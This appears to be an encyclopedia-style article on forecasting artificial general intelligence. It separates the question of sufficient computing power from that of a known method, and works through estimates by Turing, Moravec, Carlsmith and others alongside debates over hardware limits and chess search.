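# Hardware sufficiency and theoretical readiness in forecasts of artificial general intelligence

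## The two claims: enough computing power, and a method that works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that does most intellectual work at or above human level, though exact definitions differ. In the RAND Corporation review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use "most economically valuable work" as the standard and warn that much of the apparent disagreement over dates comes from people forecasting different things.

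However AGI is defined, a forecast of it makes two claims. Hardware sufficiency is the claim that computers are powerful enough, or will be by some date, for a given approach to reach AGI. Theoretical readiness is the claim that somebody already knows the ideas needed to build AGI by that approach. Either claim can be true without the other, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. For example, falling chip prices support hardware sufficiency but don't show that anybody knows what program to run.

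### Turing's estimate

The British mathematician Alan Turing distinguished the two claims as early as 1950. He proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine without seeing them and tries to tell which is which (Turing, 1950). He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

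Turing guessed the storage figure from estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that most of this capacity held visual memories, with only a small fraction serving the higher kinds of thinking. The computer then working at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, so his figure required a store some 6,000 times larger. He expected engineers to supply it, since a store of $10^7$ already looked practicable. He was even less worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

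That left the program, and Turing called the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

$$1{,}000 \times 60 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9 \text{ digits}$$

The result matches the storage capacity Turing had asked for. It assumes that nobody takes a day off and, as Turing remarked, that no work is thrown away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it.

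The hardware Turing forecast arrived early, but progress in programming fell behind his forecast. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the supercomputers of 1990 had a billion bytes of memory, about eight times what Turing wanted. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), seven years after Turing's date, that computers could still understand ordinary language only in very limited domains. A forecast of thinking machines based on the growth of computer memory would have been much too early.

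### Four combinations

Crossing the two claims gives four situations, and a forecaster should expect something different in each.

| | Somebody knows a method | Nobody knows a method |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines are powerful enough** | What remains is engineering, money and time. If no project is close, one of the two answers is probably wrong. | The date depends on a discovery, and no hardware trend gives it. The method, once found, can spread fast. |
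| **Machines are too weak** | The date follows the price of computing. The first systems will be expensive and few. | A hardware trend gives at most an earliest date, and a better method could undercut even that. |

The table's rows and columns are less independent than they look. Whether a machine is powerful enough depends on the method it runs, so a more efficient program can move the world from the bottom row to the top without new chips.

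Forecasts go wrong most easily when their authors slide from one claim to the other. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the usual argument in steps: hardware growth will make processing power beyond that of the human brain cheap within a few decades; given such power, somebody will probably write the software within another two decades; so human-level AI will arrive before 2060. The first step extrapolates a measured trend. The second has no comparable trend behind it, and as Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, observed, it is the step that critics usually attack. He thought they had a point. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no equally radical gain in machine intelligence. His explanation was that progress waits on rare inventions that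 come one after another, so that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. (He was writing before the large neural networks of the following decade, and his evidence should carry less weight now than it did then.)

The top right cell of the table is known as a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. Salamon (2011) inferred that if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level programs may run at far more than human speed from the start. Suppose that computers become able to run a human-level program twenty years before researchers find the program. If computing per dollar doubles every two years in between, the cost of running one copy falls by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, so a budget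 that would have paid for one copy at the start pays for about a thousand by the end.

Sandberg concluded that people who expect the software soon should expect a gradual transition, because the first system will use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford. He also concluded that people who expect the software late should expect a sharp transition, and he found it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual.

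### Degrees of readiness

"Somebody knows a method" can mean several things, and the difference matters more to a forecast than the plain yes or no. Theoretical readiness comes in roughly four degrees:

1. Nobody could write the program, even for an infinitely fast machine.
2. Somebody could write it, but no real machine could finish running it.
3. The principle works on real machines, and engineering remains.
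4. The system works.

Computer chess passed through all of these stages. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton, the Mechanical Turk, must have a person inside. He had noticed how fast the possible moves multiply, but he lacked the idea of a search tree, a branching diagram of every move and reply, so a faster machine would not have helped him. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would work in principle by following every legal line of play to the end of the game and choosing its move accordingly, but no computer could complete the search. By 1958 a full chess program by Alex Bernstein was running on an IBM 704, and by Moravec's account it "played atrociously". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

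Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* uses this history to warn that someone who knows how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power may still be 47 years from solving it with a real computer. *Unbounded analysis* draws a much firmer inference in the other direction, that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with a finite amount.

The calculations a forecaster can sensibly make depend on the degree of theoretical readiness. At the lowest degree, there is no program whose operations can be counted, so a figure for "the compute AGI needs" has to be based on something else, usually the brain. Once a program exists on paper, forecasters can calculate how much compute it needs, though for something like Shannon's exhaustive search the answer is absurdly high and serves only as an upper bound. Extrapolation becomes reasonable when the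 principle already works on real machines, because there are then results to extrapolate from.

### McCarthy and Moravec

The classic dispute over which claim was in doubt took place at Stanford in May 1976, between Moravec and his adviser, McCarthy. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and he blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. He compared the problem to flight. An aircraft with too little power for its weight is very hard to design, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and designers can refine the aerodynamics once they have something in the air. He believed that researchers already had brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only machines able to run them. He had little patience with colleagues who treated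 AI like theoretical physics, looking first for the laws of intelligence and leaving the machine as an afterthought.

McCarthy answered within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, but that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and argued that if only speed were missing, Moravec could run the program slowly and show the result. By Moravec's own estimates, the laboratory's computer would need about 44 hours to process one large picture as fully as the human visual system does, and a newer model would need about nine.

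This is a good argument, and it applies well beyond vision, because a method that lacks only speed should still work, just slowly. But computing power that is enough to run a finished method can be far too little to find one. Nobody writes a vision program correctly at the first attempt, and a researcher who waits two days for each result will not make many attempts. Moravec's case rested partly on this point, since he wanted more power to compare rival schemes by experiment.

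Neither man changed his view much afterwards. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's joke that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy wrote in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive. He also argued that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its programmers do not understand the mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently.

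Moravec came to believe that AI performance improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and used examples from robot vision. One MIPS is enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey shading, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. At 10,000 MIPS, a program can pick out three-dimensional objects in clutter. These examples lend his view some support, but programs improved over the same years as machines, and the examples don't separate the two effects.

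Moravec and McCarthy drew different conclusions from Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. Moravec took its victory as confirmation that machines perform well once they have enough computing power. McCarthy thought that needing to search so many positions meant programmers had substituted computation for understanding, and he expected human-level chess to take far less computation once they understood the game better.

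McCarthy and Moravec disagreed partly because McCarthy was talking about the best program that could exist, while Moravec was talking about the programs that people were likely to find. McCarthy's claim is nearly impossible to refute, because failing to find a human-level program for a 1970s mainframe doesn't prove that none exists. Moravec's question is more useful for forecasting dates, and McCarthy partly conceded this in 1976 when he said that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that the "hardware is sufficient" view could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it preposterous for sensing, where the raw sound and images alone are enough to overwhelm a computer.

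### Training, running and data

Forecasters now call computing power "compute" and usually count it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Confusing the two, which is easy to do, can cause large errors. A machine that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs about $8.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in all. MIPS is also a rate, but it counts instructions of every kind, so conversions between MIPS and FLOP/s are rough.

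Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model, a program whose behaviour comes largely from examples. Run-time compute is the computation used each time someone runs the model. Turing's storage estimate and the 1976 dispute were mostly about running programs. When people write a program by hand, their labour takes the place of training. Moravec anticipated the split between training and running in 1998. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would work through large sets of examples and distil the results into programs for the robots to carry.

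Hardware sufficiency therefore has two thresholds, one for running a human-level program and one for training it, and a machine can meet the first without meeting the second. Even if McCarthy was right that a human-level program would fit on a 1970s mainframe, training might be the only practical way to find that program, and it might require vastly more computing power than the mainframe had. This distinction also weakens Sandberg's case for a gradual transition when hardware is the limit. On Moravec's figures, a factory machine that has just finished training a robot's program could run about 1,000 copies of it at once. Its owners would therefore have a hardware overhang as soon as training ended, even if training had required every processor they could afford.

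Many current forecasts start from compute. Sarma and colleagues describe a family of models that use trends in processing power, hardware investment and training compute to project when AGI will arrive, with central estimates in the 2030s. In discussing proposals to define AGI by such quantities, they caution that input levels "do not uniquely determine capability".

Training requires data as well as computing power. Turing allowed for this when he divided his problem into the child program and its education, and he assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. Since then, those who emphasize hardware and those who emphasize methods have each tended to treat data as part of their own claim. Sandberg listed larger datasets among the benefits of better hardware. McCarthy, asked about child machines, replied that programs could not yet learn much from physical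 experience or from reading, which treats a shortage of usable data as a lack of adequate methods.

Training data does not fit well under either hardware or theory. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. Neither a faster computer nor a better theory of speech would have produced those recordings. The forum post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* lists data as a possible limit separate from hardware, software and theory, but dismisses it on the ground that the Internet holds more data than a person's genes and life experience. That comparison covers only the quantity of data and does not show that the Internet records what a surgeon or a plumber learns on the job. If the Internet lacks that knowledge, a forecaster who tracks only hardware and theory will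 expect AGI too soon.

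## Estimating how much computing power would be enough

Most estimates of the compute AGI needs start from the brain, which is known to produce general intelligence. The forecaster works out how many operations per second a computer would need to reproduce what the brain does, and treats a machine of that speed as fast enough. A known quantity used this way is called an anchor. The estimate covers only the compute needed to run the system. Training usually takes far more and must be estimated separately.

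### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec published the classic version of this calculation in 1998. He based his conversion from nerve tissue to computer instructions on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most of the nervous system, and roboticists had already written programs that do similar work.

The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. The retina gets through about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video, so matching the retina takes

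$$10^6 \text{ detections} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec multiplied the two figures to get the computing power that would match human behaviour overall:

$$1{,}000 \text{ MIPS} \times 100{,}000 = 10^8 \text{ MIPS} = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

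The first step is based on working programs, but the second, scaling up from the retina to the brain, is much less certain. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec redid the scaling by weight. He counted only the tenth of a millimetre of retina that holds image-processing circuitry, which weighs about 0.02 grams, and found the brain 75,000 times heavier. The resulting estimate still rounds to 100 million MIPS. If he had counted the retina's full half-millimetre thickness, the ratio would have been about 15,000 and the estimate five times lower.

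Scaling by the number of neurons gives an even lower answer. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would put the brain at a million MIPS. Scaling by volume, as he did, assigns ten instructions a second to each neuron in the retina and a thousand to each neuron in the brain. That difference is defensible, because most cells in the retina are simple light sensors. But the choice between volume and neuron count changes the result by a factor of 100, and the retina alone provides no basis for choosing between them.

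This hardware estimate also depends on an assumption about theory. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, granted that 1,000 instructions a second is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses each second. His figure was for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons accomplishes together. Programmers could write an edge detector because they knew what such groups accomplish in the retina, but they didn't know this for most of the brain. The estimate of 10^14 instructions a second therefore assumes that a large part of the software problem has already been solved.

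Moravec checked his figure against Deep Blue and its 200 million chess positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's speed at chess was worth

$$2 \times 10^8 \times 16{,}000 = 3.2 \times 10^{12} \text{ instructions per second} \approx 3 \text{ million MIPS}$$

Deep Blue's estimated computing power is about a thirtieth of the estimate for the whole brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were close to equal in strength, the two estimates are consistent if Kasparov's brain plays chess at a thirtieth of its full efficiency. Moravec found that plausible and counted it as support for the whole-brain estimate.

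The comparison with Kasparov is very weak support for the retina-based estimate. Nobody had measured how efficiently his brain played chess, and the figure of 1/30 is only one estimate divided by another. If the retina calculation had come out ten times higher, an efficiency of 1/300 would have looked equally plausible. Moravec conceded in *Power and Presence* (1998) that hardly anyone except Kasparov could reach 1/30. The figure of 16,000 instructions also depends on the chess programs of the 1990s. A better program would need less computing to play as well, which would change the comparison even though Kasparov's brain had stayed the same.

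### What Moravec forecast, and when

Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once their computers cost about $1,000. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI researchers in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 at one doubling a year, 2024 at one every 18 months, and 2033 at one every two years. Moravec himself forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

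In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a human-like computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Critics, among them the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, have charged him with an earlier and much worse forecast, that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, but both of the book's dates are for hardware. Moravec allowed about fifty years for machines that surpass people in every important way.

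| Year of publication | Speed needed (operations per second) | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $10^{13}$ | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 | within about 50 years |
| 1998 | $10^{14}$ | home computers before 2030 | within about 50 years |
| 1999 | $10^{14}$ | personal computers in 30 or 40 years | by 2040 |

The defenders are right about 2010, but the critics' mistake is partly understandable. Moravec also wrote in 1988 of "human equivalence" in 40 years, which some readers have taken as a forecast of human-level AI in 2028. He used words like "equivalence" for both computing power and intelligence without always saying which he meant. The 1999 dates also make the two hard to separate, because the hardware was due between about 2029 and 2039 and the robots by 2040. That leaves at most about ten years for the software,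 and possibly none.

One of Moravec's robot forecasts has clearly failed. He expected that by 2010 there would be robots the size of people, with about the mental power of a lizard, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He estimated that they would need 5,000 MIPS of computing power. High-end desktop computers already offered 1,000 MIPS when he wrote, so a shortage of hardware cannot explain why nobody could buy such a robot in 2010, unless his estimate was far too low.

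Moravec assumed that enough computing power eventually brings human-level ability. He said that if this was wrong, roboticists would still fail to reproduce some animal or human skills after their computers had matched the power of the whole brain. This test is fair in principle but hard to apply, because a persistent failure could be due to a principle that computers lack, a program nobody has yet found, or an underestimate of the brain's computing power.

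The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the other well-known forecast of this kind, and he too treated hardware and software as separate problems. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) points out that both men recognised that a fast enough computer still needs a program, and that Kurzweil gave a chapter of his 2005 book to software. Moravec's answer was that a lack of computing power was holding AI back when he wrote. Anyone who doubts this can accept his hardware dates and still reject his dates for AI.

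### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The report is much more careful than Moravec's calculation and uses four methods instead of one.

The first, which Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, adds up the operations needed to model the brain's machinery in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Neurons send one another electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. A model has to compute the effect of each spike on the receiving cell, and when each cell fires. With Moravec's 100 trillion synapses, one spike a second at each and one operation per spike, computing the effects of the spikes takes roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. More synapses or more operations per spike would raise that figure, and Carlsmith's range for this part is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

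The cost of deciding when each neuron fires depends almost entirely on how complicated a neuron is. Carlsmith lists several models that researchers have used, and multiplies each up to a brain of 100 billion neurons:

| Model of a single neuron | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks | 0.1 | $10^{13}$ |
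| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 | about $10^{15}$ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the cell's electrical currents | 1,200 | about $10^{17}$ |
| Large neural network trained to imitate a detailed neuron model | $10^7$ | about $10^{21}$ |
| The detailed neuron model itself | perhaps $10^{10}$ | perhaps $10^{24}$ |

The models span eleven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith judges that even the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are more detailed than necessary, so he uses 10^17 as his high figure and 10^13 as his low one. His reasons are that simpler models have predicted the behaviour of real neurons fairly well, that artificial networks do complex work with very simple units, and that many computational neuroscientists who have a view seem to agree. None of these reasons is decisive. An artificial network may succeed by working quite differently from a brain, and neuroscientists often choose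 simple models because they are easier to run and fit to data.

The estimate depends far more on how complex a single neuron is than on the rest of the brain's machinery. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so if each took as much computing power to model as a neuron, they would at most double the total. They probably add less, since one study that Carlsmith cites found that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Many chemical signals travel slowly and reach whole groups of cells at once, so modelling them takes little computing power.

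How detailed a simulation must be is also the main question in whole brain emulation, the proposal to copy a particular brain into software. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it in 2008. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on the subject, most participants placed the necessary detail between a network of spiking neurons and the metabolome, the full set of small molecules in a cell's chemistry. That range is very wide, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Emulation is also a more demanding goal than AGI. A program can write good software without reproducing anyone's neurons, so estimates of the computing power needed for emulation can be far above what AGI requires.

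Carlsmith's second method, the functional method, starts with the computing power needed to approximate the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec used the same method. Carlsmith applies it to the retina and the visual cortex, but gives it less weight than the mechanistic method because he doubts that existing programs fully reproduce what these tissues do and that the retina is typical of the brain. Some recent neural network models of retinal neurons suggest higher estimates than Moravec's, though Carlsmith considers them even weaker evidence.

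The third method looks for a ceiling in physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

If each FLOP in an equivalent program corresponds to at least one bit erased in the brain, the program needs at most about 10^22 FLOP/s. That correspondence is an assumption, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, but he finds arguments of this kind persuasive. The fourth method bases its estimates on how much information different parts of the brain exchange. Carlsmith describes it only briefly and hasn't checked those estimates.

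Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10 per cent. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 falls within Carlsmith's favoured range. This agreement is mildly reassuring at best, because the range covers four orders of magnitude and both men relied on the same basic facts about neurons and synapses.

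Carlsmith calls these estimates back-of-the-envelope calculations and suspects that the experts he reached leaned towards low figures. He also notes that some people assume a simple model is adequate until somebody proves otherwise, while others assume that all the biological detail matters until somebody proves it doesn't. The evidence is too thin to shift either group much. Researchers still cannot simulate the whole behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not adequately explain how the chip processes information. Researchers using the same methods could easily miss something important in a neuron.

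### How present machines compare

In 2020 Carlsmith compared his estimates with the V100, a data-centre chip that performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, and with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performed about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. Consumer hardware has since reached the V100's speed. In 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card for video games that it rates at about 10^14 FLOP/s.

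If one FLOP counts as roughly one instruction, home computers reached the power Moravec predicted about five years before his deadline. They cost twice the price he named, though inflation since 1998 accounts for most of the difference. Growth from 1,000 MIPS in 1999 to 10^14 operations a second in 2025 amounts to about 17 doublings, or one every 19 months, slower than the 12-month doubling he had reported.

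Moravec's forecast looks less accurate on memory. Home computers have reached the speed he thought necessary but have far less memory than he expected. He estimated that the brain's synapses hold the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, assuming one byte for each, and he expected computers to keep about a megabyte of memory for every MIPS, as they always had. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of its own memory, about 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain.

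Larger machines go well beyond Moravec's figure for speed. The V100 is a convenient unit for comparing the estimates, because each chip supplies 10^14 FLOP/s:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | V100 chips needed | Cost at $10,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | $10^{14}$ | 1 | $10,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | $10^{15}$ | 10 | $100,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the favoured range | $10^{17}$ | 1,000 | $10 million |
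| Carlsmith, under 10 per cent chance that more is needed | $10^{21}$ | 10 million | $100 billion |
| Detailed model of every neuron | $10^{24}$ | 10 billion | $100 trillion |

According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), AI companies are assembling clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips. Even if those chips were no faster than a V100, each cluster would supply 10^19 FLOP/s, a hundred times the top of Carlsmith's favoured range. Chips ten times faster would raise that to 10^20, and ten such clusters would reach 10^21, leaving only the bottom row of the table far out of reach.

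Moravec thought nobody would use supercomputers for AI while they were scarce. He saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to create one artificial person when millions of real people were available cheaply, so he predicted that human-like machines would arrive when home computers became powerful enough. He did expect supercomputers to train programs for large numbers of robots, but he assumed that each robot would run its copy on a modest processor. Companies now use big clusters to run their largest models as well as to train them, and spread the cost over many users. Moravec's estimate of the required power may have been reasonable, but a forecaster who assumed it had to fit a home computer's budget would have predicted sufficient hardware too late.

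### What it means to have passed the threshold

By most of these estimates, machines fast enough to match a brain have existed for years. This is good evidence against the argument that AGI is distant because no affordable computer could run it, but poor evidence that AGI is close. Carlsmith emphasizes that his figures assume the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create, and he does not estimate how hard.

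Part of the difficulty is the computation needed for training. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses as an example, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train. A computer might therefore need a billion times as long to train the network as to classify one picture with it. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his run-time figures as one input to a forecast of the computation training would require, which is a better use for them than reading a date directly off a chart of computer speeds.

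Besides speed in FLOP/s, a machine needs plenty of memory and connections fast enough to keep every processor busy. Carlsmith assumes these are available, but real machines often lack both. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much, so he regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A chip's rated speed can also overstate its useful speed. Together AI reports that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' rated capacity, and that systems answering users' requests often use less than 10 per cent. A card rated at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s that runs at 5 per cent delivers $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, a twentieth of Moravec's figure.

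Even with these corrections, hardware would still be far too weak to run a human-level system only if the brain needs something like the detailed neuron models at the bottom of the table. But the corrections do change how many copies somebody could afford to run. The forum post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers an AI that controls robots in place of human workers, and acknowledges that this scenario fails if each robot needs 10,000 high-end processors. At the V100's speed, that is 10^18 FLOP/s per robot, ten times the top of Carlsmith's favoured range. At his central figure, each robot would need ten processors. The difference between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s matters enormously for a forecast of economic effects, although a single large cluster could run at least one copy in either case.

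The estimates are also not minimums, because the brain may not do a task in the way that needs the least compute. Carlsmith points out that it is easier to show that some amount of compute is enough than to show that less would fail. Forecasters who treat 10^15 as the threshold at which AGI becomes possible are therefore misreading the estimate. AGI might need much less if somebody finds an efficient method, or much more if people find only inefficient ones.

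### The argument that hardware is reaching its limits

Moravec extrapolated a trend in computer prices three decades ahead, and forecasts of training compute still depend on an assumption about how that trend continues. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks it has effectively stopped. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that nearly all later gains have come from improvements that designers can make only once.

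Dettmers argues that a processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and that the time and energy this takes rise steeply with distance. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient but help much less with fetching, so memory takes up more and more of the chip. He says that a designer could easily put 10 exaflops, or 10^19 FLOP/s, on one chip, but that no memory system could supply it with data. Most of that capacity, which is a hundred times the top of Carlsmith's range, would sit idle.

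Dettmers's list of one-time improvements includes faster memory, circuits built for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks, and numbers with fewer digits. Designers moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then to 4-bit, and each step let the same hardware do more operations, but little is left to cut after 4 bits. He expects the remaining gains, from arranging whole racks of chips better, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

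He combines this with the claim that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. While chips improved exponentially, they offset that growth and progress stayed affordable. Without better chips, the cost grows exponentially, and he expected scaling to continue for only one or perhaps two more years. That period runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

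In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced people in the industry published detailed reasons why chips could not keep improving: the features were nearly as small as the wavelength of the light used to print them, and the chips would soon produce too much heat. Moravec records that progress then sped up. Research laboratories already had solutions, and companies paid to develop them once they were needed. A second wave of warnings came in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometres, and Moravec dismissed it for the same reason. He was right that chips would improve for many more years, but he wrongly expected components based on quantum interference to replace ordinary transistors as those reached their limits.

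This record is a reason to be cautious about any confident date for the end, but it doesn't refute Dettmers, who is mainly concerned with useful performance per dollar. That can stall even while transistors keep shrinking. In a related point, Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* argues that the long-standing trend towards more transistors per chip has either stalled already or will soon meet physical limits, depending on the measure.

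Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at the AI company Together AI, gave the most direct reply a week after Dettmers's essay. According to Together AI's summary, he argues that present systems are far from the limits of their existing chips, and that the low utilisation figures above show how much more performance better software could extract. He adds that the models available then were trained on older hardware, so their quality is weak evidence of what the newest clusters can produce. Together AI has a commercial interest in the first claim, since Fu's job is to get more performance out of GPUs, but the utilisation figures don't depend on his motives.

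Gains from better utilisation are limited, however. Going from 20 to 100 per cent utilisation would multiply useful compute by five, or a little over two doublings. That is less than five years of progress at the old hardware trend of one doubling every two years, and no real system will reach 100 per cent. Systems that answer users have more room to improve, perhaps by a factor of ten or twenty. Fu has identified a large reserve of unused computing power, but Dettmers can accept every figure and still argue that companies will use it up. The two kept to these positions when they debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the resources needed to move data and Fu stressed the performance that software leaves unused.

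Dettmers's title claims more than his hardware argument can support. If Carlsmith's central figure is about right, existing machines can already run a system that matches the brain, and they would still be able to if chip progress stopped completely. A halt would make further training runs more expensive and keep the price of each copy high. To conclude that AGI will never arrive, Dettmers must also assume that no better method will compensate for stalled hardware, which he bases on his view that current neural network designs are already close to the physical optimum. He also counts physical work as part of AGI, a more demanding standard than most forecasters use. A forecaster who accepts everything he says about GPUs should lower the projected growth rate of compute after 2027, but still has to consider whether somebody will find a method that needs less compute.

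## Asking whether a method would work with unlimited computing power

Arguments about hardware don't establish whether anyone knows how to program AGI. One way to examine that question separately is to suppose that computing is free and instant, and ask whether anyone could write the program. If someone could, the theory is ready in at least a minimal sense; otherwise, faster machines alone won't produce AGI.

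### Chess from Poe to Shannon

Poe's 1836 argument about the chess automaton is an example of failing this test. In a passage reprinted on the website History of Information, he compared the automaton with the English inventor Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so Poe could easily imagine a machine doing it. In chess, no particular move has to follow any other, and the opponent may do anything. He concluded that a mind must be choosing the automaton's moves, and he thought this could be proved mathematically. The pamphlet *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen* similarly argues that machinery moves in limited and uniform ways and so cannot respond to a changing game.

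Poe's argument against one chess machine would rule out all of them. It fails because a machine can follow a fixed rule for choosing moves even if the moves themselves aren't fixed in advance. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gave such a rule, the exhaustive search already mentioned. The machine follows every line of play to a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. The rules of chess force every game to end, so the search finishes and the machine plays perfectly.

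Shannon also showed why nobody could run it. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly $10^3$ possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives

$$(10^3)^{40} = 10^{120} \text{ variations}$$

Shannon wrote that at one variation per microsecond, calculating the first move would take more than $10^{90}$ years. This greatly understates the time, which would be $10^{114}$ seconds, or about $3 \times 10^{106}$ years. Hsu (2025) estimates in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* that modern machines are about $10^8$ times faster than the one Shannon imagined, which still leaves about $3 \times 10^{98}$ years. A table listing the right move for every position would be equally infeasible, because it would need about $10^{43}$ entries.

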